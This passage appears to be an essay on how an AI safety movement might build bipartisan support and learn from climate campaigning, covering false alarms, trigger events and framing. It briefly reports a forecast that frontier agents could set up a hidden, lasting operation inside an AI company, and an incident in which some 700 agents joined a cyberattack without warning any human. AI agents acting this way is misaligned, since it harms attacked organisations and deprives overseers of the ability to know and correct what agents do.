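American climate politics became partisan gradually. In the late 1990s Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had begun, and ten years later Democrats were far more likely to say so. AI has not split the parties like this. Republicans and Democrats have both sponsored bills, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. Campaigners could lose this bipartisan support if they borrow the climate movement's allies and slogans along with its methods. Nobody seems to have tested how conservatives react when Extinction Rebellion joins a march about AI, and campaigners should find out before they hold such marches regularly.

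False alarms are a risk even when the warning is reasonable. In late August 2026, Cotra expected that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company by the end of February 2027. The forecast concerns what agents could do, so it could be right even if nothing happens. But if campaigners drop the word "able", opponents will remember it as a prediction of disaster, as they remember "twelve years". The phrase "warning shot" may also lose its force if people apply it to every incident and life goes on as before.

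Attention fades even after a real disaster. *Notes from the other existential risk* draws on the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a movement and ready-made ideas. It notes that neither Hurricane Sandy nor the 2022 floods in Pakistan produced change on the scale of the problem. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in 2025, Social Change Lab had similarly argued that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements. At that time AI had neither a trigger event nor a widely followed leader. It has since had a trigger event and many proposed laws, so the movement is the one of Krznaric's three conditions still missing.

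People can also support action on a present harm without supporting action on the future one, even when both arise in the same way. In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, with no binding commitments. The call treats the danger as weak security. Stronger security would protect the next target like Hugging Face, but it would not explain why 700 agents joined an attack and none warned a human. Campaigners who use the break-in therefore have to keep asking for the investigation of motives METR proposed, and for a power to halt training if nobody can explain the result.
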